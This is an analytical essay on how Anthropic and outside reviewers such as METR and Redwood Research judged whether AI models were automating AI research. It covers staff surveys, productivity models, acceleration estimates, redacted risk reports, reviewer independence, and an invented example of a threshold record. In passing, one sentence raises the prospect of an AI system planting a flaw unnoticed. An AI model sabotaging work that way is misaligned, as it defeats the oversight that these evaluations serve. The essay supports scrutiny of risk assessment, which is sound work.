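Anthropic relied partly on small panels of its own staff to judge whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher. It described this in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

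| Model | Panel | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 people, mostly heavy users of its coding tool | Can it completely automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering job? | Nobody said yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 people | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software? | Five said yes at first, and none after a follow-up |
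| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 people | Does it already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, or might it within three months? | One said it already did, and four gave it a 50 percent chance within three months |

An Angoff panel estimates how a person who fits a given description would do on each test item, and someone then tests the candidate. These panels skipped both steps and judged the whole job at once. Each panelist had to decide alone what an entry-level researcher does, how much supervision to allow and what "replace" means. The question also changed from one survey to the next, so the answers don't form a trend.

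The panels were also small. Even if the first had been a random sample, zero yes answers from 18 people would be compatible with up to 15 percent of all staff saying yes. Five yes answers from 16 people would be compatible with anything from 11 to 59 percent. Heavy users are worth asking because they know the model's failures well, but they may also have rearranged their work around what it does best.

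The follow-up in February is the most doubtful step. Some of the five who said yes had also given answers that didn't fit with a yes, such as that the model couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had meant an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. It was sensible to check, but checking only the people who said yes could only lower the count. If one in five answers of either kind was a misunderstanding, checking everyone would have changed one yes to a no and about two of the 11 noes to yeses. In April, Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall again after a similar follow-up, but it did not do one.

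The respondents also had a stake in the answer, because a yes would have brought expensive new requirements for their employer, and staff at AI companies usually own shares in the company. A colleague who asks them to reconsider a yes reminds them of this, even unintentionally. An outside interviewer who questioned everyone without knowing their first answers would have avoided much of the problem.

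METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered the February survey. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. METR criticized the survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

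METR was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, namely its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. That evidence is reasonable support for a verdict in May, but most of it did not exist in February, when Anthropic had to decide.

### Redwood Research on "four times as productive"

Anthropic estimated that AI progress would double only if the fourfold productivity gain that its staff reported with Mythos Preview were roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that readers can't tell what "productive" means here. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, distinguishes several meanings, including these:

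- Serial speed-up: AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
- Parallel speed-up: AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees.
- Current work: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The third is the easiest to achieve. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, when each would have taken an hour by hand. Current work is ten times as fast. But if the researcher would have made only one chart without AI, and the other nine add little value, the team has gained very little.

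Redwood takes the first meaning and estimates its effect on AI progress. It assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms, one-third from using more computing power for training, and that staff need computing power to test their ideas. With that computing power unchanged, and *L* as the serial speed-up:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

| Serial speed-up (*L*) | Speed of AI progress |
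|---|---|
| 1.55, Redwood's own guess for Anthropic | 1.2 times |
| 4, if the survey meant this | 1.75 times |
| 5.3 | 2 times |
| 40, ten times the survey's answer | 5.4 times |

On this model, either Anthropic was much closer to doubling its progress than it thought, or its survey measured something other than serial speed-up. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the speed-up needed for a doubling anywhere from 3.7 to 21. Even 21 is well below 40, so the objection to Anthropic's "ten times larger" is more reliable than any single figure in the table.

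Redwood recommends surveying people who have thought about these definitions in detail, even if they don't represent the whole staff. That would give clearer answers, but people who think a lot about AI forecasts may share an outlook. A company could instead keep its random sample and train those people to use one definition, with worked examples, before asking them for a number.

Output records are an alternative to surveys. Anthropic found that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that eight times the code implies researchers get more than twice as much done overall. The result depends on new code being as good and as concise as old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

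### METR's finding on the July models

By the summer of 2026, tests could provide little evidence that a model was below the threshold. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR had tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks without finding the upper limit of what the model could do.

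In August, Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. In it, the company acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster but denied that it had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because models were close to the top scores on the best task-based tests.

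METR also read the private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

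Both versions may have been honest descriptions of the same evidence. If the central estimate is 1.97 and the error is a few tenths in either direction, "not yet two" is the best guess and "possibly above two" is also true. But a company that acts only when its best guess passes two treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If it had treated a miss as nine times worse, it would have acted well before the estimate reached 1.97.

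The finding also came late, as METR's review was published nearly four months after the date the report applied to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz commented on the report's publication in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

On the same day, METR published its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

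| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

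Readers can check only some of this. Anthropic removed the reasons for the 80 percent, along with other evidence, from the public version. METR saw material it could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

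In early November, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

Treating the confidence interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40 percent chance that the index was growing more than twice as fast. The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, progress without it would have been about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI would have sped progress up by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18), short of two. At the top of the interval, the same calculation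 gives 2.06. Cotra's conclusion could be right, but METR's public figures don't establish it.

They suggest that Redwood's guess about staff productivity was too low. In Redwood's formula, a factor of 1.6 corresponds to people working about 3.3 times as fast, which is closer to the survey's 4 than to 1.55. The comparison is rough because METR's period includes several months of models newer than Mythos Preview. Cotra argues that the current figure may be about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but their reports don't fully independently support her estimate because staff were among METR's sources.

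### The same problem in a different place

Anthropic stopped using the entry-level job as a threshold partly because nobody could say confidently whether a model could do it. The threshold that replaced it, based on the rate of progress, has had most of the same difficulties.

Someone still has to choose what to measure. The index depends on well-specified tasks with clear answers, so it covers research about as unevenly as the benchmarks do. Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of those benchmarks. METR considers the link between the index and broader ability in real work uncertain.

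Someone also has to choose a baseline, either a date for the job (for a job threshold) or a period of normal progress (for a rate threshold). If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if Anthropic's early scores were too low, the acceleration looks larger than it was. The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz reports that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added models that Anthropic used internally but had not released. Outsiders could not have added those models.

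The hardest step is judging how much of a doubling is due to AI. To do this, an assessor has to know which research tasks AI does, how well it does them, and what people would have achieved without it. The assessor would answer these questions directly under a job threshold, but under the rate threshold answers them only at the end, in a single guess of "perhaps 80 percent".

A company can also cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described signs that it might soon. So progress at Anthropic may have doubled while people were still doing essential parts of the work. A company that watched only for full replacement would have missed this, which is a strong reason to keep the rate threshold. But it is better to measure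 both, because the rate alone would tell a company little about which jobs AI could take over next, or where an AI system could plant a flaw unnoticed.

### Whether there is a true answer

Trying to reduce error assumes that a correct answer exists. Job analysts disagreed about that assumption in two papers in 2000.

Juan Sanchez and Edward Levine argued that much of job analysis should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions about hiring, training and pay, not by its accuracy. Analysts usually treat the average of many ratings as the truth and individual differences as error. But two people with the same title may do the job differently, and no instrument can measure a task's importance independently of people's opinions.

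Robert Harvey and Mark Wilson replied that there is an objective reality in job analysis, provided that analysts describe observable work. For example, someone else can check whether an engineer restarts training runs, and how often. In their view, the problems come from vague scales and from asking people to rate abstract traits that nobody can observe. They also thought consequences were a poor test of the data, because an organisation can make good or bad decisions whatever the quality of the description.

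Harvey and Wilson seem right about most of what goes into a threshold call. The number of projects a system completed, out of 60, and the minutes of supervision each one took are facts. They think a company should rely on such records, give little weight to a survey that asks whether a model could "replace" someone, and accept that its call can turn out to be false.

No observation could show that the 70 percent cut was the true standard for a junior researcher, because the figure depends on whom the company is willing to keep. Sanchez and Levine's approach works better here. The company would ask what happens if the cut is wrong and how much precision the decision needs. For the July models, whether Anthropic would have protected them differently would matter more than whether the factor was 1.97 or 2.03.

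Judging a job description by its consequences is risky when the company making the decision also pays for the safeguards. A description that postpones expensive safeguards benefits the company in the short term, and the company may not discover that it missed the automation until after the damage is done. So the company should use consequences to set the cutoff and the amount of testing, but leave the job description and the test results to people who can check them against records.

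### What a defensible call contains

A threshold call is defensible if someone who disagrees with it can find the step they disagree with. The following record is for the imaginary company, and all the entries are invented:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specification | Weakest junior kept on the model-training team; job as of 1 January 2025; no more supervision than that junior received |
| Task list | 60 tasks, which job holders say cover 91% of their time; the rest is mostly informal help to colleagues |
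| Raters | Eight people, four from outside the company, scored the work without knowing who or what had done it |
| Tests | 60 short projects under the junior's conditions, and four lasting several weeks; the company rejected 11 others that nobody could score |
| Combining rule | Share of short projects completed, with the long ones as a check |
| Cut | Standard of 70%, lowered to 62% because a miss would cost nine times as much as a false alarm |
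| Result and uncertainty | 64% completed, standard error 6.4 points, about a 17% chance of meeting the standard; two of the four long projects completed |
| Dissent | Supervisor C put the standard at 63%, which the system would have met |
| Outside review | A reviewer rescored 15 projects, agreed on 14, and considered the cost ratio too low |
| Call | Treat the threshold as reached, apply the safeguards now, and test on 180 more projects within six weeks |

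The company triggers its safeguards although it thinks the system probably falls short of the standard. If the system's completion rate is still 64 percent after all 240 projects, it will be below the 65 percent cut for the longer test, and the company can reverse the call. The company should settle the first six entries, from the specification to the cut, before it tests the system. If it changes one afterwards, it should publish the result under both the old and new versions.

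The record should include dissent because a consensus alone doesn't show how close the decision was. Anyone who saw the evidence should be able to add a signed or anonymous objection, and the company should not ask dissenters to reconsider unless it asks everyone. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, and Brinsa notes that this was the judgement of most of the staff who worked on the assessment, so readers know it was not unanimous.

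The value of an outside review depends on its terms, which varied during 2026. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of a different risk, or remove any part of the text, though it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In November, Anthropic could still remove confidential material, but METR could disclose any removal and whether any finding depended on the removed material. Reviewers should have at least that right, because without it readers can't tell whether a review has been censored.

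Reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A company can reduce the pressure on reviewers by guaranteeing several years of access in advance and by letting a second reviewer it did not choose see the same evidence.
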